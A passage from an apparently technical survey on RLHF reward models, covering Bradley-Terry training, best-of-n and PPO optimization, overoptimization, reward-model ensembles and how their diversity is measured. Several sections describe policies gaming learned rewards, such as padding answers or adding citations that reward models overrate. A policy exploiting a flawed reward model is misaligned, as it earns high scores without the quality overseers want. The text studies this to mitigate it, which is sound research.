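# Reward Model Diversity and Its Effect on Ensembles and Conservative Objectives in RLHF

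## Reward models, overoptimization and the case for using several models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) finetunes a language model to give answers that people prefer. Human raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any answer a numerical score. Further training then pushes the language model, called the policy, towards answers that score well. Because the reward model learns from a finite set of comparisons, some of its scores are wrong, and optimization tends to steer the policy towards answers that the reward model scores too highly. A common precaution is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and to distrust any score on which they disagree. How well this works depends on the ensemble's diversity, meaning how much its members' errors differ.

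### Learning a score from comparisons

Each item of preference data holds a prompt, two responses to it, and a label for the response that the rater preferred. The reward model itself is usually a pretrained language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. To get from two such numbers to a prediction about the rater's choice, researchers nearly always use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

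p(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, and r is the reward model's score. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training minimizes the average of the loss −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the response the rater preferred and y⁻ is the other one. The loss is close to zero when y⁺ has a clear lead and grows steadily as y⁻ moves further ahead.

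The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) write this as r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x), where C(x) is any number that depends only on the prompt. Because C(x) doesn't affect the loss, no amount of preference data can determine its value.

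With a single reward model this is harmless, since a shift that all responses to a prompt share cannot change which of them scores highest. With several models it is a real nuisance. Suppose two models both prefer response A to response B by one point, but one scores them 2 and 1 while the other scores them 12 and 11. The two agree completely about the preference. Yet the variance across their scores is 25, which looks like violent disagreement, and the lower score always comes from the same model. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the minimum and the median across members are meaningless under these conditions. Their fix is a small extra penalty on the square of r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻), which pulls each pair of scores towards a centre of zero and thereby pins down C(x). *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating the uncertainty of reward models, uses the same penalty and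 describes it as crucial and often overlooked. (Reward models that learn from labels on single responses, such as "factual" or "not factual", do not have the problem.)

The offsets make raw scores harder to interpret. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten reward models under identical conditions and scored the same responses with all ten. The median variance of the preferred response's score ranged from 3.81 on chat prompts to 5.14 on safety prompts. Offsets could account for some of that variance, so the paper also computed the variance of the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores, which constant offsets don't affect. The models still differed on the gap, though much less on reasoning prompts.

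### Two ways of optimizing against the score

In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This optimizes for reward without changing the policy's weights, and a larger n means stronger optimization.

Researchers usually measure the strength of optimization by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy and its starting point. Take a response that the new policy produces, ask how many times likelier it has become than it was under the old policy, and take the logarithm; the KL divergence is the average of that quantity, in units called nats. For best-of-n there is a simple bound:

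KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, sampled up to n = 12,500 responses per prompt. The natural logarithm of 12,500 is 9.43, and subtracting the fraction (n − 1)/n, which is almost exactly 1, gives a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. Doubling n adds at most 0.7 nats and doubles the compute, and generating and scoring 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts already took roughly 700 GPU hours.

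This expression is only an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Much of the earlier literature had treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n soon returns the better output nearly every time, and the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 8.4 at n = 12,500. The two values are close when the policy is unlikely to produce the same response twice in n draws, which is probably true of long free-form answers but not of answers to yes-or-no questions. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound by a different method.

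The alternative is to change the policy itself by reinforcement learning, most often with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that makes many small updates, each of which raises the expected reward a little. Left to itself, PPO can carry the policy very far from ordinary text. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty from the reward:

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_init(y | x)]

The fraction is the probability of the response under the current policy π divided by its probability under the initial policy π_init. If training has made a response a hundred times more likely, the logarithm is 4.6, so the penalty is 0.046 points with β = 0.01 and 0.92 points with β = 0.2.

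The penalty applies to movement in every direction from the starting policy, regardless of where the reward model is wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that raters have generally not labelled samples from the starting policy, so the reward model may be scoring outputs unlike its training data even before the policy moves. They add that moving away is often the aim, because a policy that stays close to its starting point misses real improvements where the reward model is right.

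### What goes wrong

Overoptimization is the point at which further gains in the learned reward stop improving true quality, or make it worse. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. People had often seen it, but measuring it takes a great many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score, which first rose and then fell as the proxy score kept rising. Writing d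 for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gold score with d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score fell more gently.

Gao and colleagues start from a toy case in which the proxy score equals the true reward plus independent noise. Picking the highest score then selects partly for quality and partly for noise, in proportion to their variances. If both follow a bell curve with the same variance, half of any apparent gain is real. This explains why the proxy overestimates the gain, but the true reward would still rise, only more slowly. They attribute its actual decline mainly to the reward model having to score answers unlike those in its training data. Suppose that longer answers were always better within the training data. A reward model could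 then learn that length is good without limit, and optimization would push the policy to lengths where this is false.

Later studies that use this design share its limits. A gold reward model can be wrong about what people want, and the experiment does not measure that error. Gao and colleagues also warn that the results might not transfer to real raters because reward models correlate substantially with one another. Their gold model and proxies all came from the GPT-3 family.

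Several remedies are available, but each has a drawback. In this experiment, the KL penalty made the gold score settle earlier, much as stopping training early would have, but did not raise the gold score attainable at a given KL divergence. These results may be sensitive to the training settings. A larger reward model helps, but it has to be pretrained. More preference data also helps, and a recent follow-up, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), studies how much, using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. In its theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the starting policy brings no further gain because there are too few comparisons to support it.

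They tested the dependence on data by raising M from 600 to 300,000 and recording the best gold score that best-of-n could reach. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M fitted these peak scores with an R² of 0.992, and log M fitted them almost as well, at 0.990. It is therefore clearer that growth is slow than what exact form it takes. The test used neither human raters nor actual policy training. The slow growth is still discouraging, because the square root of log M rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over that 500-fold increase in data.

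### Several models instead of one

An ensemble takes fewer resources than most of these approaches. Coste and colleagues started from one pretrained model and finetuned it five times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the new output layer and the order of the training examples. They didn't need to pretrain another model or collect more labels.

When the members of an ensemble make different errors, one member's mistake can show up as a disagreement with the others. Eisenstein and colleagues give an example in which a policy trained to be a helpful assistant produced an off-topic reply and one reward model gave it a positive score. That score alone would have rewarded the policy for changing the subject, but combining it with the other members' scores dampens the error. In the toy case above, replacing the single noisy proxy with the average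 of five whose noise is independent cuts the variance of the noise to a fifth, so that five sixths of an apparent gain is real instead of half.

Averaging is the mildest way to combine the scores of ensemble members, and one member that overestimates the reward by enough can still raise the mean. Conservative objectives lower the reward where members disagree. Worst-case optimization (WCO) takes the lowest score, while uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO) subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean.

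Disagreement between ensemble members is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which better data or models could reduce. Preference data also contain inherent randomness. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) uses the usual term for this, aleatoric uncertainty, and notes that it cannot be reduced. Human raters agree with one another only about 60 to 75% of the time, according to the studies cited by Coste and colleagues, who flipped a quarter of their synthetic labels in some runs to imitate the raters' disagreement.

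Suppose two reward models each predict the probability that a rater will prefer response A to response B. If both predict 50%, they agree that the choice is a toss-up. If one predicts 90% and the other 10%, at least one of them is badly mistaken. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, so the variance of the rater's label is 0.25 in both. *RewardUQ* describes the standard way to split this variance into an epistemic part and label randomness. The epistemic part is the variance of the models' predictions, and the label randomness is the average of the label variances that each model predicts. These are 0 and 0.25 when the models agree, and 0.16 and 0.09 when they disagree. *AERO* (2026), a method for deciding which comparisons should get expensive feedback, uses a similar split based on entropy, in which the epistemic part also comes from disagreement across plausible models.

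In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward is a fixed function of prompt and response, and all randomness in the labels comes from the rater's choice. *RewardUQ* adopts this assumption, so any spread in the reward scores that remains after removing the offsets counts as epistemic uncertainty. Some other researchers add random noise to the reward itself, which makes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty harder to separate.

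However, an ensemble can reveal uncertainty only where its members disagree. In another example from Eisenstein and colleagues, the policy gave a long-winded reply that never answered the question, and every member scored it positively. The mean and minimum scores were both high, and the members did not disagree enough to flag the problem, so no aggregation rule could have corrected the score. The same happens in the toy case. If the five proxies have identical noise, their average is as noisy as any one of them, half of any apparent gain is still false, and the variance across members is zero. The errors in real ensembles fall somewhere between independent and identical, so the protection an ensemble gives depends on how strongly its members' errors are correlated.

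## Why reward models with equal accuracy disagree

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. Two reward models can be equally accurate on this test and still score an optimized policy's responses very differently. The differences can come from the training comparisons and the raters who judged them, from randomness in training, or from the pretrained models they were built from.

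### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform about equally well on data like the training data. They compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations, which has infinitely many solutions. Training and held-out testing narrow the choice to models whose expected loss on the training distribution is close to the lowest attainable value, but do not distinguish among them. Incidental details such as the random seed determine which of these models training returns, and the models can behave very differently on other data.

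Suppose a reward model can use two features of a response, its accuracy u and the number of sources it cites v, and that u and v are always equal in the training data (on some suitable scale). Then every reward of the form

r(x, y) = a·u + (1 − a)·v

gives the same scores on that data, and no comparison drawn from it can determine a. Take two models with a = 0.9 and a = 0.1. Their scores differ by 0.8(u − v), which is zero on all the training and held-out data. If a policy learns to add citations without becoming more accurate, v rises while u stays put, and the two models drift apart. Held-out accuracy gives no warning of this.

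D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failures, where the training data favour the wrong feature. In one of their examples, a skin cancer classifier relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Any model that fits such data well should use the ink, so retraining with a new seed won't help. RLHF has similar cases. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. A reward model that predicts those preferences well has to reward dead links.

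Disagreement within an ensemble can expose errors caused by underspecification, because those errors differ between members, but not a structural failure, which gives every member the same error. D'Amour and colleagues tell the two apart in much the same way, by training several models identically and checking whether their performance on a difficult test varies or drops for all of them together.

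### Twenty-five models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for underspecification in reward models. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch with five random seeds at each of three sizes: base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). For each of three tasks, they then finetuned every pretrained model five times on the reward data, changing only the seed. This produced 25 reward models per size for each task, or 225 in total. In the TL;DR task, the policy summarizes Reddit posts. In Helpfulness, it replies to a user as an assistant. In XSum/NLI, it summarizes news articles, and the reward model judges whether the summary is factually consistent with the article.

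The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. The XL models averaged 71.4% on TL;DR, 69.2% on Helpfulness and 91.3% on XSum/NLI, with standard deviations of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 percentage points, respectively. Across all tasks and model sizes, the standard deviation was at most 1.2 points.

The researchers then had one reward model, the ranker, pick the best of 64 summaries and compared its score for the winner with the other models' scores. They also checked how often two models would have picked the same summary. The results for TL;DR were as follows:

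| | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | 65.8 ± 0.3% | 69.3 ± 0.7% | 71.4 ± 0.8% |
| Ranker's score for its own choice | 1.99 | 2.91 | 2.88 |
| Score from models with the same pretraining | 1.91 | 2.74 | 2.63 |
| Score from models with different pretraining | 1.71 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| Same choice, same pretraining | 59% | 55% | 43% |
| Same choice, different pretraining | 30% | 26% | 26% |

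A randomly picked summary scored 0.67 on average at XL, so the ranker's own scores showed a gain of 2.21 points. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by models with the same pretraining and 1.68 when scored by models with different pretraining. Scoring with a separately pretrained model therefore removed about a quarter of the apparent improvement.

Some drop was inevitable because the ranker's own errors helped decide which summary won. But both groups of outside models scored the same summaries and had no part in choosing them, so the 0.28-point difference between the groups reflects pretraining.

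The agreement rates are above the 1.6% expected if two models chose at random, and they probably make the problem look worse than it is, since several of the 64 summaries may be almost equally good. As the models grew, agreement between models with the same pretraining fell from 59% to 43%, while agreement between models with different pretraining barely changed. The scores don't show this change. Finetuning seeds evidently mattered more at XL than at base, though still less than pretraining seeds. The pattern was similar on Helpfulness, where XL models choosing the best of 32 responses agreed 47% of the time if they shared pretraining and about 35% if they didn't.

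Reward models disagreed more about the policy's outputs as reinforcement learning progressed. Every 2,000 steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell during training, most when the KL penalty was weak, and was substantially lower for pairs with different pretraining.

Part of this fall could occur because a heavily optimized policy produces five summaries of similar quality, which are hard for any reward model to rank. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less accurate when both responses in a pair had high scores, and suggested that the similarity of such responses might be one reason. Similar quality wouldn't explain why pretraining made a difference, however.

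The experiment also leaves open which aspect of pretraining matters. The pretraining seed determined both the initial weights and which text the model saw, because training stopped before one full pass through the corpus. Separating the two effects would require pretraining some models that differ only in their initial weights and others that differ only in their training text.

### Different samples of comparisons

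Eisenstein and colleagues trained all the reward models for a task on the same data. In practice, another team would have collected different comparisons, which would also make its reward model differ. Bai and colleagues had tested this earlier by splitting their preference data in half and training a reward model on each half. They optimized a policy against one reward model and used the other only to monitor progress, repeating this for seven policy sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

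The two reward models' average scores rose together at first. They diverged after about 150,000 training samples, when the reward model used for optimization gave the higher average. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. Bai and colleagues called the experiments inconclusive because the two reward models might fail in the same way.

Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both reward models came from base models pretrained on the same data, so the gap between them may understate how far the policy had gone wrong. Their own XL results on TL;DR suggest how large this effect could be. The ranker's score exceeded that of models with the same pretraining by 0.25 points and that of models with different pretraining by 0.53. A monitor that shared the ranker's pretraining would thus have detected slightly less than half the discrepancy that a separately pretrained monitor detected.

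The comparison is rough because all the models in the later study learned from the same preference data. Even the separately pretrained models used the same pretraining corpus, so a monitor pretrained on quite different text might have shown a larger gap.

The amount of training data also affects how much reward models disagree. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) used the same split design, training two 3-billion-parameter reward models on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons. One model then picked the best of n responses, with n as high as 256, and the gap between the two models' scores widened as n grew. In tests with training sets of 100 to 10,000 comparisons, the models were least consistent when trained on the least data.

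They proposed an alternative with far fewer parameters to fit. A language model grades each response on 13 features, such as factuality and readability, and a logistic regression with 14 coefficients combines the grades into a score. Two of these models, trained on separate data, became consistent with each other after only about 500 comparisons. This is expected if underspecification causes the disagreement, because 500 comparisons can determine 14 coefficients but not 3 billion. The consistency is weaker evidence that the scores are right, because the two models share one grader and any mistake in its grades affects both. Quality did improve somewhat. On a dialogue dataset, another language model acting as judge preferred the responses chosen by the new method to random ones 74% of the time, against 59% for an ordinary reward model with the same underlying language model.

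How soon the scores diverge also depends on the dataset. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) compared models trained on separate subsets of two public datasets. On HH-RLHF, which contains Bai and colleagues' dialogues, the models diverged only slightly, and only at high n. On SHP, a collection of online questions and answers, they diverged markedly from about n = 4. Agreement within an ensemble on one dataset therefore may not carry over to another.

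### The same comparisons, different seeds

Two reward models that share a pretrained model and a dataset can differ only through randomness in training. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) copied one pretrained model several times and gave each copy a randomly initialized output layer (the reward head) and its own resample of the data. They finetuned all the weights, so the copies could differ in every layer, but the ensembles still gave disappointing results. Gleave and Irving suspected that the shared pretrained model was the cause.

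Training fewer weights gives reward models even less room to differ. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) describes an ensemble built from LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices that modify a language model whose own weights stay fixed. The paper reports that random initialization alone did not produce satisfactory uncertainty estimates and attributes this to a lack of diversity.

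The ten reward models in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* are an extreme case. They are ten heads on a single network with 2 billion parameters, which the researchers froze before training the heads together. The frozen network turns a prompt and response into a list of 2,048 numbers, z(x, y), and member i multiplies them by its own weights wᵢ:

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ · z(x, y)

If the network represents a good response and a bad one by the same z, each of the ten members must give both responses the same score. The members can differ only in how much weight they give each number in z.

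Even that disagreement may be partly temporary. The Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the weights of a linear head, so no head can get stuck in a poor local minimum. With long enough training, the ten heads should make nearly the same distinctions, except along directions that the training pairs leave undetermined. The researchers trained them for only half an epoch, so some of the spread may be left over from the random starting values rather than caused by gaps in the data.

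### What a reward model inherits from its base model

A reward model starts with everything its base model learned in pretraining, and a few tens of thousands of comparisons may not change much of it. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence so far in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They examined ten leading open reward models from the leaderboard of RewardBench, a standard benchmark, all built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma.

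They ask a question that calls for a one-word answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and have the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the reply. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), an earlier paper by the same group, introduced this technique and found that rankings differed starkly even between models from one developer. Two models from the same developer, with the same preference data, had different top answers: the Gemma-based model ranked variants of "Love" highest, and the Llama-based model ranked variants of "Freedom" highest. The choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently the ten models ranked tokens.

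The later study used 54 versions of the question, along with word lists that psychologists had already validated. Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement ("success", "skills"), and Gemma-based models to words about relationships ("love", "friends"). The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. The groups' averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), a medium-sized effect.

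The difference was already there in the language models. When Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Llama and Gemma themselves assigned to these words, they found the same split, even in versions that had undergone no instruction tuning. They also used a mathematical trick to compare the families directly. KL-penalized training turns an initial policy π₁ into an optimized policy π₂, and one can work backwards from any two models to the reward that would have turned the first into the second:

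r(x, y) = c(x) + β log [π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)]

Here c(x) depends only on the prompt. The comparison used a small Gemma model as π₁ and a small Llama model as π₂, and gave extra weight to words that at least one of them was likely to produce. "Freedom" had the highest reward and, apart from a formatting mark, "Love" had the lowest. "Freedom" had a higher reward than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models tested, and the gap generally grew with model size.

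This evidence leaves open whether preference training could remove the difference, so they finetuned their own reward models from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, using the same comparisons and settings for both. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed early, then stabilized about a third of the way through training without closing. The choice between two datasets made little difference, but the amount of data mattered, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to bring the models close together.

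That threshold doesn't apply to all reward models. Those built on Qwen, a third model family, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000, although their training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text and may have preserved its biases too. For comparison, Eisenstein and colleagues trained their Helpfulness reward models on about 22,000 examples.

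One-word answers differ greatly from the responses that reward models normally score, and the training experiments covered only two dimensions of value. Llama and Gemma also differ in architecture, vocabulary and training text, and the study does not establish which of these is responsible. Still, comparing random seeds could not have revealed what the study found, because five reward models built on Llama with different finetuning seeds would probably all share its tilt towards "Freedom", and the variance of their scores would not show it.

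### Raters who want different things

If two reward models make opposite predictions about the same pair of responses, at least one is wrong, unless they learned from different groups of raters and each is right about its own group.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, attributes differences between raters to ambiguity, fatigue, task instructions and expertise, as well as disagreement about values. The pool of raters can also be small. At one stage of Bai and colleagues' project, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, the researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

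Much of this variation behaves like noise. If 70% of people prefer A to B, two raters picked at random will give the same label only 58% of the time, and two teams that ask one rater per comparison will collect noticeably different datasets. With enough comparisons, though, their reward models should converge on the same probabilities. Recording the raters' disagreement more fully also helps. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public datasets with several labels per comparison, which let a reward model learn from the split among raters instead of a majority vote.

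When reward models disagree because their training labels reflect different values, the disagreement doesn't average out as noise would. In an approximate example of this, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to pick the more helpful response in some conversations and the more harmful one in others, and trained separate reward models to favour helpfulness and harmlessness. Each model performed much worse than chance on the other's data. Noise could only have pulled accuracy towards 50%, so the two models must have systematically opposed each other. This makes sense when someone asks how to pick a lock, for example, because a full answer is the most helpful response and a refusal is the least harmful.

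In that case the conflict came from the instructions, and training a reward model on both kinds of data resolved it. The model learned to favour helping with ordinary requests and refusing harmful ones, because the prompt usually indicates which standard applies. A reward model has no such cue when two groups of people give opposite labels to the same pair of responses.

Suppose half of all raters prefer A with 90% probability and the other half prefer B with 90% probability. Every member of an ensemble trained on everyone's labels will give A and B equal scores, so the members will agree. If each group has its own reward model instead, each model will score its group's preferred response 2.2 points higher than the other. Collecting more labels would make these scores more precise but wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

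Both models are therefore right about their own raters, and their disagreement does not reflect epistemic uncertainty about what either group wants. Each is wrong only relative to some other target, such as the average preference of the whole population, and the developer has to choose that target. A conservative objective penalises this disagreement as if it were epistemic uncertainty. It would lower the scores of both A and B, and might favour a bland third response that nobody much likes or dislikes.

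To tell a clash of values from a mistake, researchers need to know who gave each label. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) uses two datasets that record this, PRISM and COMMUNITY, whose raters were recruited from varied social and cultural backgrounds. In both, different raters respond to some of the same prompts, so researchers can check whether a disagreement between reward models matches one between people.

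Combining reward models may often do little to add opinions that the individual models represent poorly. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared the opinions implied by reward models' scores on survey questions with the answers of different demographic groups. Each group ranked similarly under all the reward models, so groups that one model represented poorly tended to fare poorly under the others.

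## What diversity means and how it is measured

Researchers use "diversity" to mean at least three things: an ensemble's members can have different weights, give different scores or make different errors. Only different errors make the ensemble more accurate than its members, because one member's mistake can then offset another's. Errors are also the hardest to measure because finding them requires knowing the right answer, so researchers often compare weights or scores instead.

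### Different weights

Two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units together with all their connections changes the weights but not the output.

*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* measures diversity from the weights of its adapters. Each adapter adds the product BA of two small matrices to a layer's weights. The matrix A has only a few rows, say eight, and the paper stacks all the members' A matrices vertically. The rank of this stack is the number of linearly independent rows. For five members, it would be 8 if all the A matrices were identical and 40 if all the rows were linearly independent. Rank is hard to optimize and counts a tiny difference as much as a large one, so the paper instead uses the nuclear norm (the sum of the matrix's singular values),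 divides it by a measure of the overall size of the weights, and uses the result in training to make the members more different.

This measure ignores B, so it cannot show whether differences in A change any score. Before training, LoRA fills A with random numbers and sets B to zero. Five random A matrices have almost no redundancy, so the measure starts close to its maximum, even though BA is zero for every member and none of the five adapters changes the language model. The limitation remains after training makes B nonzero.

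### Different scores

With M members, the variance of the rewards for a response y to a prompt x is

V(x, y) = (1/M) Σᵢ (rᵢ(x, y) − r̄(x, y))²

where r̄ is the members' mean score. Its square root, the standard deviation, is the uncertainty estimate in the LoRA paper. Two variants use pairs of responses. The variance of reward differences replaces each score with the gap dᵢ = rᵢ(x, y₁) − rᵢ(x, y₂), and the variance of preference probabilities replaces it with σ(dᵢ), the probability that member i assigns to a rater preferring y₁.

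Other measures use only the order in which two members rank n responses. Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σₖ δₖ² / (n(n² − 1))

where δₖ is the difference between the two ranks of response k. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Agreement on the top response is simply the share of prompts for which both members rank the same response first.

Suppose model A gives three responses 2, 1 and 0 points. Model B always scores 3 points above A, model C doubles A's scores, and model D swaps A's top two. Comparing each of them with A gives very different pictures:

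| | B (5, 4, 3) | C (4, 2, 0) | D (1, 2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of rewards, averaged over the responses | 2.25 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Variance of the gap between the first two | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Variance of the preference probability for the first two | 0 | 0.006 | 0.053 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Same top response | yes | yes | no |

The variance of the rewards ranks the models in exactly the reverse order of how much their preferences differ from A's. It is largest for B, whose preferences are identical to A's, and smallest for D, the only model whose highest-scoring response differs from A's.

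The other measures also miss some differences between ensemble members. Gaps of 9 and 11 points have the same variance as gaps of −1 and 1, although only the second pair implies opposite preferences. Preference probabilities separate these cases, but they barely change when a member inflates an already high score, because the sigmoid is nearly flat there. PPO maximizes the score itself, so those extra points still affect the policy.

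Rank correlation ignores the size of the gaps between rewards, so swapping two nearly identical responses counts as much as swapping a good one with a harmful one. Agreement on the top response has the same weakness. It also depends on the number of candidates, which makes the 26 to 59% agreement among the T5 models hard to interpret. However, top-response agreement does suit best-of-n, which uses only the highest-scoring response.

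### Centring and scaling

Anyone using the variance of the rewards should first remove differences that don't affect preferences. Centring subtracts a member's average score from each of its scores. An average over the whole dataset is enough to remove a constant offset like B's 3 points, but removing the prompt-dependent offset C(x) requires a separate average for each prompt. Scaling then divides the centred scores by the member's standard deviation, which gives z-scores, the form in which Eisenstein and colleagues present their example rewards. In the example above, A, B and C all become (1.22, 0, −1.22), while D becomes (0, 1.22, −1.22).

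Scaling removes differences in confidence between reward models. In the Bradley-Terry model, an offset doesn't change the preference probabilities, but scale does. C gives the first response an 88% chance of beating the second, while A gives it 73%. If C is overconfident, scaling hides that error. Without scaling, however, C has twice as much influence as A on the ranking by mean score.

The choice of responses used to compute the averages also matters. If a policy learns to exploit one member, that member's scores rise across the policy's responses, and centring on the latest of those responses would subtract the inflation that should reveal the exploitation. Averages from a fixed set of responses, such as samples from the starting policy, avoid this.

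The ten reward heads in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* show how much the correction can matter. The table gives the variance across heads on four parts of RewardBench, first for the preferred response's raw score (on a scale of 1 to 20) and then for its gap over the rejected response:

| Variance across heads | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
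| Raw score, mean | 4.22 | 4.95 | 5.56 | 4.71 |
| Raw score, median | 3.81 | 4.53 | 5.14 | 4.44 |
| Gap, mean | 2.37 | 0.80 | 1.56 | 0.09 |
| Gap, median | 1.38 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.01 |

By raw scores, the heads disagree least on Chat. By gaps, they disagree most on Chat and hardly at all on Reasoning.

The share of variance due to offsets can be estimated roughly by assuming that a head's score is the sum of an offset common to both responses and an independent deviation for each response. The offset cancels in the gap between the two scores, so the gap's variance comes from two deviations, and half of it is the part of a single score's variance that offsets don't explain. On this assumption, offsets account for 72% of the raw variance on Chat, 86% on Safety, 92% on Chat Hard and 99% on Reasoning.

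The means of the gap variance are also well above the medians, so a minority of pairs accounts for much of the disagreement. The average disagreement over a dataset is therefore a poor guide to the disagreement on any particular response.

*Wrong Together* (2026) provides related evidence from outside RLHF, using several language models to simulate human users' answers. Disagreement between the models distinguished valid from invalid estimates better for contrasts than for absolute levels (AUC of 0.87 versus 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

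Training can also create misleading offsets. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) compares training ensemble members separately with training them jointly to minimize the error of their average. Joint training can shift some members' outputs up and others' down, which makes the ensemble look diverse without changing its average. On four regression datasets, removing each member's constant offset typically cut the diversity of the jointly trained ensembles roughly in half. Joint training also hurt accuracy in image classification, where five small networks reached 62.7% on ImageNet when trained jointly and 68.1% when trained separately.

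That study did not test reward models, but the LoRA paper's training loss also uses the members' average score. The preference part of that loss does not stop members from drifting in opposite directions, which would raise the standard deviation that the paper uses as its uncertainty estimate.

Even after centring, a variance estimated from a few members is noisy. If the members' scores are normally distributed, the standard error of the variance is about 71% of the true value with five members and 47% with ten. In a simulation in *Risk-Aware Alignment*, policies that ignored uncertainty ended up worse than their starting point in 3.4% of trials. Weighting rewards by a variance estimated from five members reduced this figure to 2.3%, but using only three members raised it to 5.2%.

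### Different errors

With labelled comparisons, researchers can check directly whether members make the same mistakes. If members i and j misrank shares eᵢ and eⱼ of the pairs, the correlation of their errors is

(P(both wrong) − eᵢeⱼ) / √(eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)eⱼ(1 − eⱼ))

If two ensemble members are each wrong on 30% of pairs and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 9% of pairs, and the correlation between their errors will be zero. If both are wrong on 25% of pairs, the correlation is 0.76.

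This measure depends on accurate labels. Suppose two members rank every pair correctly, but a quarter of the labels are wrong. Both members appear to fail on the same quarter of the pairs, so the correlation between their apparent errors is 1. Measuring errors on an optimized policy's responses also requires fresh labels or a gold reward model.

### The ambiguity decomposition

For a mean score and squared error, there is an exact relationship between diversity and accuracy, which Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published in the mid-1990s. Let s be the true reward of a response. Each member's error splits into two parts:

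rᵢ − s = (rᵢ − r̄) + (r̄ − s)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the members gives

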